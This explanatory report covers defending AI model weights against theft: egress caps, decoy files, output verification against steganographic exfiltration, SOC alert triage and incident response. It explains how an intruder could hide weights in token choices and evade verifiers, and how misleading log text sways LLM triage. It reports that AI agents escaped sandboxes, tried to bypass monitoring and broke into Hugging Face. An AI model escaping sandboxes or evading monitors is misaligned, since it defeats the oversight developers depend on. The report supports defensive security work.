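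In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary egress caps around the environments that hold its weights. ASL-3 is the company's security standard, aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Anthropic described the caps as more experimental than its other new controls and hoped eventually to set them low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected. Introducing the caps had already forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped with detection generally.

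The caps remained in use in 2026. In February, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls on its "multi-terabyte" weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still lists them, but the company redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without indicating which six. These accounts do not give the size of the cap, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

#### The spare capacity problem

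A cap on outbound data has to leave room for busy periods, and a thief can use the spare capacity without disrupting service. Suppose a site sends customers 800 gigabytes a day under a daily cap of 1 terabyte. A thief who used the whole allowance could copy 2 terabytes of weights in two days, but customers would notice the outage at once. Using only the spare 200 gigabytes a day, the thief would need ten days, or about 17 hours if the weights were compressed to 144 gigabytes.

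*Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model. With outgoing data capped at that level, stealing the model's weights would take about one day. Rinberg argues that the cap is still worthwhile because it gives other monitoring time to work against a theft that would otherwise finish before anyone could respond.

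He also suggests compressing the model's answers before they leave the protected servers, which would allow a tighter cap. A language model can compress text well because it is good at predicting the next word. In tests on chatbot conversations, this losslessly reduced the text to about 9% of its original size, which would raise the minimum time for a theft from one day to 11. Asking the model to shorten its own answers reduced them to about 3% on mathematics and coding problems, but the customer would no longer receive the original wording.

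The developer would pay for additional computing on both sides of the cap. A thief who compressed the weights 14-fold would also roughly cancel the 11-fold gain, leaving the minimum time at less than a day.

#### Caps on training clusters

Bandwidth caps suit inference servers because answers are much smaller than weights. On a training cluster, however, staff may need to send whole checkpoints to another site. Copying 2 terabytes in an hour requires 4.4 gigabits per second, and a cap that allows this would also let a thief copy that much in an hour. The organization could require staff to lift the cap for each approved copy, or could send checkpoints on encrypted drives instead, but both options slow the work down.

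Nobody has settled how low a bandwidth cap should be. *Open Questions*, which accompanies a draft standard for SL5, lists the specific thresholds as still undecided.

### Few approved exits

A cap limits only the traffic that passes through it, so a thief could avoid it by using a forgotten gateway. Closing all but a few approved routes also gives the SOC fewer places to watch and makes unusual traffic easier to recognize. For example, compute nodes might have no direct internet access, with software downloads going through one proxy and exports through one transfer service.

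Cloud providers' own policies can also solve the problem of identifying whose storage received a file. Anthropic uses them to prevent weights from being written to storage outside its security perimeter, which would include a thief's account at the same provider, even though its network address looks familiar. The company also rejects sensitive operations requested from unapproved network locations, which makes stolen credentials harder to use from elsewhere.

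The burden falls mainly on researchers, who have to wait for approval whenever a project needs a new destination. Exceptions made for urgent work tend to accumulate. In 2025, Anthropic listed resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses as work it still had to do.

The approved exits also become attractive targets. OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through the server that supplied their software packages. A proxy that every node can reach needs at least as much monitoring as the nodes behind it.

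### Decoy model files

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a decoy model file that raises an alert when someone loads it. The decoy uses Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a file is loaded. NVIDIA adds code that looks up a domain name unique to that decoy, and the lookup reaches a monitoring service that alerts the owner. The model still works normally, so the person loading it may notice nothing.

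The same property makes Pickle dangerous, because a malicious file can run code on the machine of anyone who opens it. NVIDIA recommends safer formats such as safetensors and presents the decoys as another use for Pickle where an organization still needs it. A company that kept one important model in Pickle after moving the rest to safetensors would look suspicious, or at least careless.

The alert may also come too late or not at all. A thief can copy the decoy without loading it, and the lookup fails if the thief opens the decoy on a machine without internet access. If the lookup succeeds, the decoy has probably already left the network, perhaps along with the real weights.

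Logging access to the decoy solves much of this problem. The file system can raise an alert as soon as someone reads the file, whatever its format. The SOC would have to exempt backup programs and scanners that read every file. On Lustre, it would also have to turn on the recording of file openings.

NVIDIA says decoys are easy to create and need no maintenance. A convincing decoy of a frontier model would take up terabytes, but that is a small share of the storage on a cluster that holds petabytes. Anthropic said in 2025 that it used honeypots and similar deception. But an intruder who already knows the path to the real checkpoint has no reason to open the decoy.

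### Checking a model's answers

Even an inference server with a tight cap on outbound data has to send answers to users, and an intruder who controls it could hide stolen data in those answers, a technique known as steganography. At each step, a language model selects its next token from several plausible candidates. The intruder could let the stolen data determine the selection, and the text would still read normally.

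Brown and colleagues estimate how long such a theft would take with the formula

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

where T is the number of days, M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

They assume a model with 1.8 trillion parameters and up to 200,000 accounts, with a tenth of the output carrying hidden data. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing the weights 32-fold, which is more than the accuracy tests support, reduces this to 188 days. If each account also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed weights takes less than four days. The formula uses a fixed daily chance of detection, although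 200,000 coordinated accounts would surely attract more attention than 200.

#### Repeating the model's choices

Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting hidden data by checking whether the model should have produced the answer it gave. A number called the seed determines all the random draws behind a model's choices. In one common method, the server gives every possible token a score, adds a random amount determined by the seed, and picks the token with the highest result. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token.

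The system therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server reruns a random sample of the prompts. This server can check all the tokens of an answer at once, which is several times more efficient than generating them one after another. If the two servers' results differ, the cause may be hidden data or an ordinary software fault.

Uncompromised servers also sometimes produce different tokens from the same input. GPUs round the results of their calculations, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible outcome. The verifier has to accept these differences, so the intruder can still hide some data in them.

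The size of that room has a mathematical limit. If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some position, the intruder's choice there can carry at most log₂ k bits. Suppose it accepts two tokens at 2% of positions and only one everywhere else. The average is then at most

0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token.

A free choice among 100,000 tokens could carry nearly 17 bits of hidden data. For the Qwen3-30B-A3B model, Rinberg and colleagues found that their method could limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information sent, slowing a theft at least 200-fold.

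#### Assumptions, costs and false alarms

This limit holds only under strong assumptions. The intruder must have no other way to send data out, such as a second network connection or signals hidden in the timing of answers, and must not be able to control the logs or the verification server, or predict which answers the server will check. The tests covered only text, and Brown and colleagues estimate that hiding data in images, audio or video would make a theft much faster.

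Checking can require little compute because it does not need to cover every answer. A service that sends 1 terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes per answer, sends 500 million answers. If 1% of them carry hidden data, a sample of 100,000 answers, or 0.02%, should include about 1,000 of them. The developer still has to keep a trusted copy of the model and its software on separate machines.

The false positive rate is less clear. Rinberg and colleagues give it as less than 10⁻² (1%) in their summary and as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the main text. If the rate applies to each token, any flagged token raises an alert, and errors are independent, a legitimate 500-token answer would cause a false alert about 5% of the time at the lower rate and more than 99% of the time at the higher one.

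In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the method as an alarm that goes off at the first token rated "dangerous". The alarm never detected theft by an intruder who did not know the seed, yet it went off in every stream of honest answers. The intruder chose tokens to which the model gave a high probability, and the method rated these only "suspicious". In the honest answers, rounding errors occasionally produced less likely tokens, which it rated "dangerous". Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine the ratings into an alarm, so the result counts against this alarm rule more than against checking answers in general.

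#### Adding up evidence over many answers

The new study replaces the single-token alarm with a running score. It first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch too large for a near tie to explain easily. The score starts at 1, rises after each answer with such a mismatch and falls after each answer without one.

Suppose 5% of honest answers contain a large mismatch. The system might multiply the score by 4.8 when it finds one and by 0.8 when it does not. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is

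(0.05 × 4.8) + (0.95 × 0.8) = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. Four large mismatches in a row would take it from 1 to about 531. The actual system combines seven scores for mismatches of different sizes and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. If future honest traffic resembles the traffic used to set it up, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

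In tests on four models, the system detected the intruder without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. The researchers built the 1,000 test streams by repeatedly sampling the same recorded answers, so the result is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent trials. A software update or a change in what users ask could require new measurements.

An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied. On Qwen3-32B, the system always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token, because honest servers running that model disagreed more often.

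A leak that slow still makes a large model hard to steal. One terabyte of text is about 250 billion tokens, at roughly four bytes each. At 0.03 bits per token, an intruder who could use every token would get just under 1 gigabyte a day. Stealing the 2-terabyte model would take nearly six years, and stealing the copy compressed to 144 gigabytes would take about five months. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak in only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slowing the leak does not protect small secrets.

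There is little public evidence that anyone uses these checks in production. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing the scheme in real-world settings, but they do not describe those settings. MIRI lists prototype network taps by Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. Taps like these could record prompts and answers independently of the inference server. Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both studies, but the ten controls Anthropic listed in February 2026 do not include checking a model's answers.

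## False alarms, base rates and alert fatigue

Every method of detecting intruders also flags harmless activity, and someone in the SOC has to check what it flags. Attacks are so rare compared with ordinary work that even a detector with excellent test scores can produce thousands of false alarms for every few attacks it finds.

### False positives, benign true alerts and fatigue

A false positive, or false alarm, is an alert about an attack that did not happen. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of how SOC staff judge alarms, a SOC manager describes a company that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. Every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting data from a database.

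A benign true alert, which analysts often call a benign trigger, is a correct detection of something harmless. For example, a rule may correctly flag every outdated version of Java at a company that needs the old version and has already accepted the risk. On a cluster, an alert about a node sending out a terabyte is a benign true alert if the transfer is an approved backup.

The SOC has to improve the rule to stop a false positive, but for a benign true alert it has to supply information that the rule lacks, such as a list of approved backups. Published statistics often combine the two, and the false positive rate (the share of harmless events that a detector flags) includes both.

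*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) describes alert fatigue as analysts' tendency to miss real attacks when false alerts overwhelm them. It may have contributed to the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues think the staff there may have been skeptical of the alarm.

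### The base-rate calculation

The base rate is the share of all events that are malicious. In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' rule to show how strongly it limits a detector. For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false positive rate f,

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks.

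Suppose a cluster records 10 million events a day, 10 of them malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 9.9 correct alerts a day on average and about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%.

Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the SOC needs more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

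Catching all 10 malicious events instead of 9.9 would leave precision at about 0.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.001% would raise precision to 9%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in a million. The example's base rate of one malicious event per million is close to the roughly two per million in the real Los Alamos login records that Larroche used.

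Axelsson's example was a small office with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false.

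The calculation treats every event separately, but a SOC needs to catch an intrusion only once. If all ten malicious events belong to one intruder, a detector with a 30% chance of catching each event has a 97% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that the detector's misses are independent, but an intruder who evades a rule once may evade it every time. Even so, a SOC can often use a stricter threshold that misses some events and raises far fewer false alarms.

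### Studies of analysts

Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. They then interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The "99% False Positives" in the study's title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. The interviews suggested that most of the alarms described as false positives are benign true alerts.

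The interviews also showed how much analysts depend on local knowledge. In one SOC, staff investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. The networking team had installed it without telling them, although the two teams sat next to each other.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 employees of a working SOC to judge real alarms from their own systems. The participants were right 83% of the time but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. The sample is small, but the result points to a practical problem, because if an analyst cannot explain why an alert is harmless, a colleague cannot check the decision or turn it into a better rule.

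According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. At those rates, even if they could read all 10,000 alerts in the example, they would escalate 2,000 to 3,000 false alarms a day and dismiss at least one of the ten malicious events.

Overloaded analysts take shortcuts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, mentions suppressing whole classes of alerts and reading only those that a tool rates as severe. An intruder who sets off only minor alerts can then go unnoticed.

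Alahmadi and colleagues studied SOCs that protect companies and government bodies, not clusters. The limits on human attention probably apply in both settings, but the mix of alerts may differ.

### Alerts at a supercomputing center

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurements from a cluster environment. It analyzes 115 million alerts raised between 2018 and 2022 by the network monitor at NCSA, a US supercomputing center. From December 2020, the monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic system handled 45% of these, usually by blocking the address responsible, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

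| Cause of the alert, December 2020 to July 2022 | Share | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | A hijacked server scanning other networks |
| Failed attacks | 27% | Scans from outside, password guessing |
| Benign true alerts | 49% | Security tests by contractors, staff scans, logging failures |
| Unknown | 24% | Could include any of the above |

The successful attacks set off 1,114 alerts, 1,101 of them from a single hijacked server. The other two attacks set off 12 alerts and 1 alert. The share of real alerts therefore depended mostly on how many alerts one intruder set off. Even in that case, an analyst did not block the server until 7:11 a.m., more than three hours after the first alert at 3:44.

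Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 produced no relevant network alert, and users or other outside sources reported them. In two of these cases, the intruder stole only a small amount of data, such as credentials or meeting notes. A SOC that only tries to reduce its alerts could make such attacks even harder to find.

The study covers one center and leaves out alerts from software on the machines themselves, so the real workload was higher.

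#### Why harmless research looks suspicious

NCSA's network is open to researchers around the world, so a login from an unfamiliar country is weak evidence of an intrusion. Partner organizations run websites on the center's machines under outside domain names, and this set off 1.4 million alerts intended to catch hijacked servers. Web crawlers contact many machines in quick succession, as an intruder's scanner does. Some services are also allowed to move large amounts of data around the network.

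Poor records made the problem worse. Other departments ran scanners without properly informing the SOC. A SOC member also set up a test scanner without documenting it, and it appeared in the data as the most persistent attacker, active on 573 days.

An AI company's cluster is usually less open, but its researchers also collect web data, copy huge files and run programs that nobody has seen before.

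### Alerts caused by a laboratory's own agents

AI agents add to the problem because they sometimes actually do what the detection rules look for. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, a September Axios report, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior. Mills also reported that models had escaped from sandboxes (isolated test environments) and tried to bypass monitoring.

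These are incidents under investigation, not SOC alerts, so the total is not comparable with NCSA's figures. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior. Some of the attempts failed, and most incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

The companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs or more, which partly explains the total. In one set of experiments, on tasks that were impossible to complete without escaping the sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. Ordinary work should produce a lower rate, but at 1.5%, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

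An alert about an agent leaving its sandbox is a correct detection, but the SOC cannot assume that the agent's activity is benign. OpenAI's responders let a hacking test continue in June 2026, two weeks before agents from the same series of tests broke into Hugging Face.

Agents also make some signs of a stolen account less reliable. A security executive says in Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026) that an intruder who hijacks an employee's AI account is harder to notice because companies expect agents to work at odd hours.

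A laboratory could give each agent its own account and record which test the agent belongs to and which machines it may contact. The SOC could then filter out the permitted actions and investigate everything else, including an agent's attempt to reach a machine outside its test.

### Reducing the number of alerts

Grouping combines related alerts into one case, so analysts don't have to open each one. The 1,101 alerts from NCSA's hijacked server, for example, could have been a single case. But grouping can discard evidence. NCSA's monitor summarized scans without listing the machines scanned, so Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts they studied. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which NCSA keeps for two years. A grouped alert should therefore keep links to the original records.

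Better detection rules can prevent some alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules create much more unnecessary work if they do not limit repeated alerts or distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Very general rules also create more work, although rule writers make them general to catch more attacks.

#### Requiring independent signs

A SOC can also wait for two signs of an attack before raising an alert. Uetz and colleagues give the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and high outbound traffic. Each is common, but all three on one machine within a day may mean that malware is stealing data.

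If two detectors each have a false positive rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, both will flag a benign event only once in a million times. Alerting only when both flag an event would cut the 10,000 daily false alarms in the example to 10. The SOC would still catch 9.8 of the ten malicious events on average, and about half of the alerts would be real.

However, harmless signs often occur together. A researcher facing a deadline may work at night and copy more data than usual. If the second detector also flags 5% of the first detector's false alarms, 500 false alarms remain and precision is only 2%.

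Uetz and colleagues tested a method that ranks alerts instead of waiting for a fixed combination. It scores alerts by their severity, how many alerts and different types occur close together, how rare they are, and whether they recur at regular intervals. Across eight datasets, a real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when ranking by severity alone. If this held for the 10,000 false alarms in the example, a real alert would still rank below 800 false ones on average. The datasets came from one company network and four test environments, not from a GPU cluster.

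Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with infrastructure similar to Google's, where the attacks included thefts of model weights. One method gives each person, machine or job a risk score r and updates it with every new sign:

new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

The weight w is smaller for signs that occur often. Two signs with weights of 0.4 and 0.5 raise the score from 0 to 0.7, which is enough for an alert. The score halves every six hours.

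Canale measured how many attacks each method found if analysts could handle ten false positives a day. Simple signature rules found none. The scoring method found 49%, and a version that used better-tuned rules and passed risk between related accounts, machines and jobs found 71%. That version found 97% of the attack types known when the rules were tuned, but only 30% of newer types. Another method found 62% of attacks, but only 32% when there were ten times as many people and events.

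A fading score also detects fast attacks better than slow ones. A thief who copies a little of the weights each day may never reach a high score. Making the score fade more slowly would help, but when Canale lengthened the score's half-life from one hour to 24, false positives rose from about 10 to 120 a day.

#### Filtering by job context

A cluster's job records can explain many benign true alerts. If a node sends out a terabyte, a filter can look for a matching approval. The last row of the table shows the result if such a filter removes 90% of the remaining false alarms without removing any real ones.

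| Method | False alarms a day | Malicious events caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| Two independent signs | 10 | 9.8 | 50% |
| Two related signs | 500 | 9.8 | 2% |
| Two related signs and a job filter | 50 | 9.8 | 16% |

A team could check 60 alerts in about five hours, and some detectors produce fewer. Hopper, for example, raised about nine false alarms a day at Dropbox.

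Filters can also hide attacks. An intruder who takes over an account with a standing approval may meet all of a filter's conditions, and an exception may outlast the project that needed it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exclusions added to silence false positives accumulate and persist in detection rule sets. Each exception should therefore have an owner, a narrow scope and an expiry date.

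### Triage by language models

A language model can do the first check of an alert in place of an analyst. In Canale's system, the model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and facts about the accounts and machines involved. It returns a verdict, a confidence score and the events it relied on. If the verdict is "benign" and the confidence score is at least 0.7, the system closes the alert. Google's Gemini 4 cost about one cent per alert, so checking the example's 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $100.

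#### Measured accuracy

Models judge alerts very well when someone else has selected the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 97–98% of alerts correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 89–96%. But one of the two test sets contained only five real attacks, and each model missed one of them, which is a miss rate of 20% despite the high overall accuracy.

Language models can miss many attacks when they have to search for the evidence themselves. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,247 alerts and let it search a SIEM for related activity. They tried five common ways of organizing its work, and each missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The model often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless, although it might have searched in the wrong place. Asking the model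 to review its own decisions made the results worse, with one method correcting 16 errors but introducing 79.

The researchers then divided the work among several agents. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third decides between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

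Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in that test, far more than a SOC would normally see. The system wrongly escalated about 1% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms in the example to about 100, and fewer than one in ten of the remaining alerts would be real. Nearly all the attack alerts also concerned scans of web servers in an office-type network, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system would handle alerts about stolen checkpoints.

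#### Missed attacks and manipulated logs

Wrongly dismissing an alert usually does more harm than a false alarm, because the intruder keeps their access and nobody looks at the alert again. Canale therefore counted the attacks whose alerts were all removed from the analysts' queue. Two Gemini models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected.

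An intruder can also influence the model's verdict by writing misleading text into the logs it reads. Canale found that plausible explanations worked better than direct instructions.

Limiting the model's authority reduced the number of attacks it missed. In Canale's final system, the most serious alerts went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the others only with a confidence of at least 0.9. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the model missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. In a second set of simulations, it missed four of 23.

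#### Hugging Face's experience

After its triage system flagged the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyze the intruders' recorded actions. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face's account is evidence that such a triage system can catch a real intrusion, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often the system would do so.

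An AI developer could use a model to sort routine alerts and have a person review every alert about unapproved access to weights. Staff should also regularly stage harmless test attacks and check a random sample of the alerts the model closes, because they would otherwise have no reason to look at an alert closed by mistake.

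## Responding to a suspected theft of weights

When an alert suggests that someone is copying a checkpoint, the team often has to act before it knows whether the alert is a false alarm. A fast transfer can finish before anyone investigates it, and the owner cannot take the copy back.

### Why weights differ from passwords

Nelson and colleagues describe two steps that follow containment (stopping an incident from spreading). Eradication removes the intruder's means of staying or returning, such as malware, stolen accounts and unfixed flaws. Recovery restores systems to normal operation and confirms that they work.

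An owner can make stolen passwords or keys useless by changing them, but changing or deleting the owner's copy of stolen weights has no effect on the thief's copy. The thief can run the weights on other hardware without contacting the owner's systems. After the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

A thief who copied an encrypted checkpoint cannot use it without the key, so the team has to find out whether the thief could also have accessed the key. Replacing the key protects only files encrypted with the new one. The old key still opens the stolen file, so the owner has to either keep the old key secret indefinitely or destroy it after re-encrypting the remaining copies.

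### What a playbook would contain

A playbook lists the actions people should take in a particular kind of incident. Nelson and colleagues do not provide one because they think the details vary and change too much for a single fixed publication. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published an AI playbook in January 2025, but it mainly covers how companies and the government share information about AI incidents.

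No AI developer appears to have published a full playbook for responding to stolen weights, so the last column of this table is inferred from how clusters work and from past intrusions.

| Step | General advice from Nelson and colleagues | Application to weights (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | State in the policy who may disconnect or shut down equipment | Let the analyst on duty block outbound traffic without asking anyone |
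| Declare an incident | Apply criteria chosen in advance | Count an unexplained read of a whole checkpoint plus a rise in egress as an incident, even before anyone has linked the two |
| Contain | Choose measures by type of incident and by how long each can stay in place | Close the exits first, then disable the account and isolate the node |
| Preserve evidence | Follow set procedures and consider whether there may be a prosecution | Turn off automatic reimaging and log deletion |
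| Eradicate | Identify every affected machine | Also check backups, inference servers and other sites that hold the weights |
| Recover | Check backups for signs of compromise before using them | Compare checkpoints with fingerprints stored elsewhere, since the intruder may have altered them |
| Close | Apply set criteria and write a report on the incident | Record separately whether the weights left, because that question may outlast the repairs |

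### A Saturday night, hour by hour

Suppose a company is training a model on 4,000 nodes. The same cluster stores a 2-terabyte checkpoint of another, unreleased model. At 11:10 p.m. on a Saturday, a service account begins reading every file in that checkpoint. Nobody on duty recognizes the account's name. At 11:20, the node it is using starts sending 2 gigabits per second, or 15 gigabytes a minute, to an outside cloud storage service. The SIEM raises an alert at 11:25.

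#### The first half hour

The analyst checks whether anyone has approved the transfer and whether the account has a registered owner. She finds no approval and no owner, and she blocks the traffic at 11:35, after 225 gigabytes have left.

The amount of data transferred equals 11% of the original checkpoint, or 45% of a copy compressed to four bits per parameter. It is also enough for a complete 144-gigabyte copy, though the intruder would have needed to prepare one that small beforehand. The analyst cannot yet tell which version the data came from, so she should not assume that she stopped the theft in time.

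The responder cuts the outbound route before disabling the account, because disabling the account might not end a connection that is already open, and the intruder may have moved the data to a second machine under another name. She blocks the destination at the proxy, then blocks everything the node sends outside the cluster. If another node starts sending data, she closes every exit except those that customers depend on. The training network can stay up because the training job does not need the internet.

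Next, she disables the account, revokes its tokens and isolates the node from the rest of the cluster. She leaves the node running, because switching it off would erase its memory.

OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts gives staff 30 minutes to pause the activity. At 2 gigabits per second, 450 gigabytes could leave in that time. A block on outbound traffic is easy to reverse, so it makes sense to impose it at once and use the 30 minutes to decide whether to lift it.

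#### Who is called

At 11:40, the analyst calls the incident lead, who then coordinates the response. The lead brings in the engineers responsible for storage, the network and the training run, then the head of security and a lawyer. By midnight, the lead should have reached an executive with the authority to stop the run. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, this incident needs both escalation (bringing in more people or time) and elevation (involving higher management).

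The lead also calls the cloud provider that received the data. The provider can see whose storage account it went to and may agree to freeze that account. If the thief has not yet copied the files elsewhere, a freeze may be the only chance to contain the stolen copy.

#### Before anyone rebuilds a node

From midnight, the team preserves the evidence it will need for the investigation. It stops the scheduler from sending new jobs to the node and turns off any automatic cleaning or reimaging that would run when the current job ends. It copies the node's memory first, then its disks and containers. It also suspends log deletion across the cluster and exports short-lived data such as Lustre's job statistics.

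The responders write down everything they do and when. These records help distinguish their actions from an intruder's, since a responder who logs in as an administrator at 1 a.m. leaves much the same trace as an intruder would. Nelson and colleagues recommend protecting the records, which may describe unfixed flaws or name people under suspicion.

Between about 2 and 6 a.m., the team searches every other machine for the same account, tokens and destination. It replaces any credentials the intruder could have read from the node. The team should rebuild the node only after someone has checked that the copies of the memory and disks are readable.

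#### What would end the alarm

On Sunday morning, a storage engineer says that the account is hers. She set up a new backup on Friday and forgot to register it.

Her explanation is plausible, but she could have carried out the theft. The team should ask the cloud provider to confirm that the receiving storage belongs to the company. It should also look for a record of the backup that predates the alert, compare the files sent with those the backup was meant to copy, and check that nobody used the account's token from another machine. If these checks all support her explanation, this was a benign true alert, and the team can register the backup and lift the block.

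Knowing who owns the account is not enough, just as it was not enough at OpenAI to know that a security test had caused the June 27 scanning.

If the explanation for the traffic doesn't hold up, the incident stays open even though the traffic has stopped. The team can declare recovery complete once it knows how the intruder got in, has closed that route, has replaced the exposed credentials, and has monitored the restored systems long enough to trust them. Even then, it may not know whether the intruder took a usable copy of the weights.

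### Cutting the intruder off or watching

The analyst in the example cut the traffic after ten minutes. She could instead have watched the intruder to learn which other accounts and machines they controlled.

A team might watch before acting because a partial response warns the intruder. Someone who loses one account may switch to another that the team has not found, erase evidence or wait a few months. In the Stakkato case, cleaning one center's machines did not reliably keep the intruder out. A team that first maps all the intruder's access can remove it in one coordinated step.

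Nelson and colleagues say that one way to watch an intruder is to redirect them to a sandbox and record what they do there. They advise consulting the legal department first and warn that delaying containment can be dangerous.

The case for cutting the connection is much stronger once weights are being copied out. If the analyst had let the transfer run, the whole 2-terabyte checkpoint would have been gone by 1:33 a.m. Whatever the team learned in those two hours might have helped it remove the intruder, but could not have brought the weights back.

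The team can respond differently to different parts of the intrusion, closing the route to the weights at once while it keeps watching an account that has no access to them. It could also slow the transfer instead of blocking it, so that the intruder sees what looks like a poor connection. At 10 megabits per second, 36 gigabytes would leave in eight hours. This is less than 2% of the original checkpoint but a quarter of the 144-gigabyte copy, and more than enough to include passwords or source code. Slowing the transfer is therefore hard to justify unless the team knows what the intruder is sending.

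Watching an intruder makes more sense earlier in an intrusion, when they have reached a login node but no system that can read a checkpoint. Even then, the team should decide in advance what would make it stop watching, such as any attempt to contact the storage system.

### Who may stop a training run

Stopping the run in the example would idle 32,000 GPUs. At $3 an hour each, that costs about $96,000 an hour, and the work done since the last checkpoint would be lost. The people who would have to approve stopping the run often have a deadline to meet.

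In many cases, the training run can continue because the stolen checkpoint belongs to another model and the team can isolate the suspicious node without touching the job. Stopping is reasonable if the intruder has root on nodes in the run, controls the scheduler or can change the training code. The intruder could then copy the new model as it develops, or alter it in ways that nobody notices until much later.

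Suspending the job in the scheduler would leave the weights in GPU memory, where an intruder with root might still read them. The team would therefore have to cut the affected nodes off from the outside and other systems, or save a checkpoint to storage the intruder cannot reach and then end the job.

According to Nelson and colleagues, an organization's leaders may keep the authority to shut down critical services, and its policy should name the roles that hold such powers. Because an executive may be unreachable at night, a developer could let the incident lead stop a run for up to four hours and require an executive's approval for longer stops. In the example, a four-hour stop would cost about $384,000 in computing, or 0.2% of a $200 million run. The head of the training team should be consulted but should not have a veto.

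### When the suspect is an employee

An alert about an employee's account does not show whether the employee or someone with their password is responsible. Calling the employee is a quick way to find out, but it warns them if they are responsible. If weights may be at risk, the analyst should cut the outbound route and save the relevant logs before calling.

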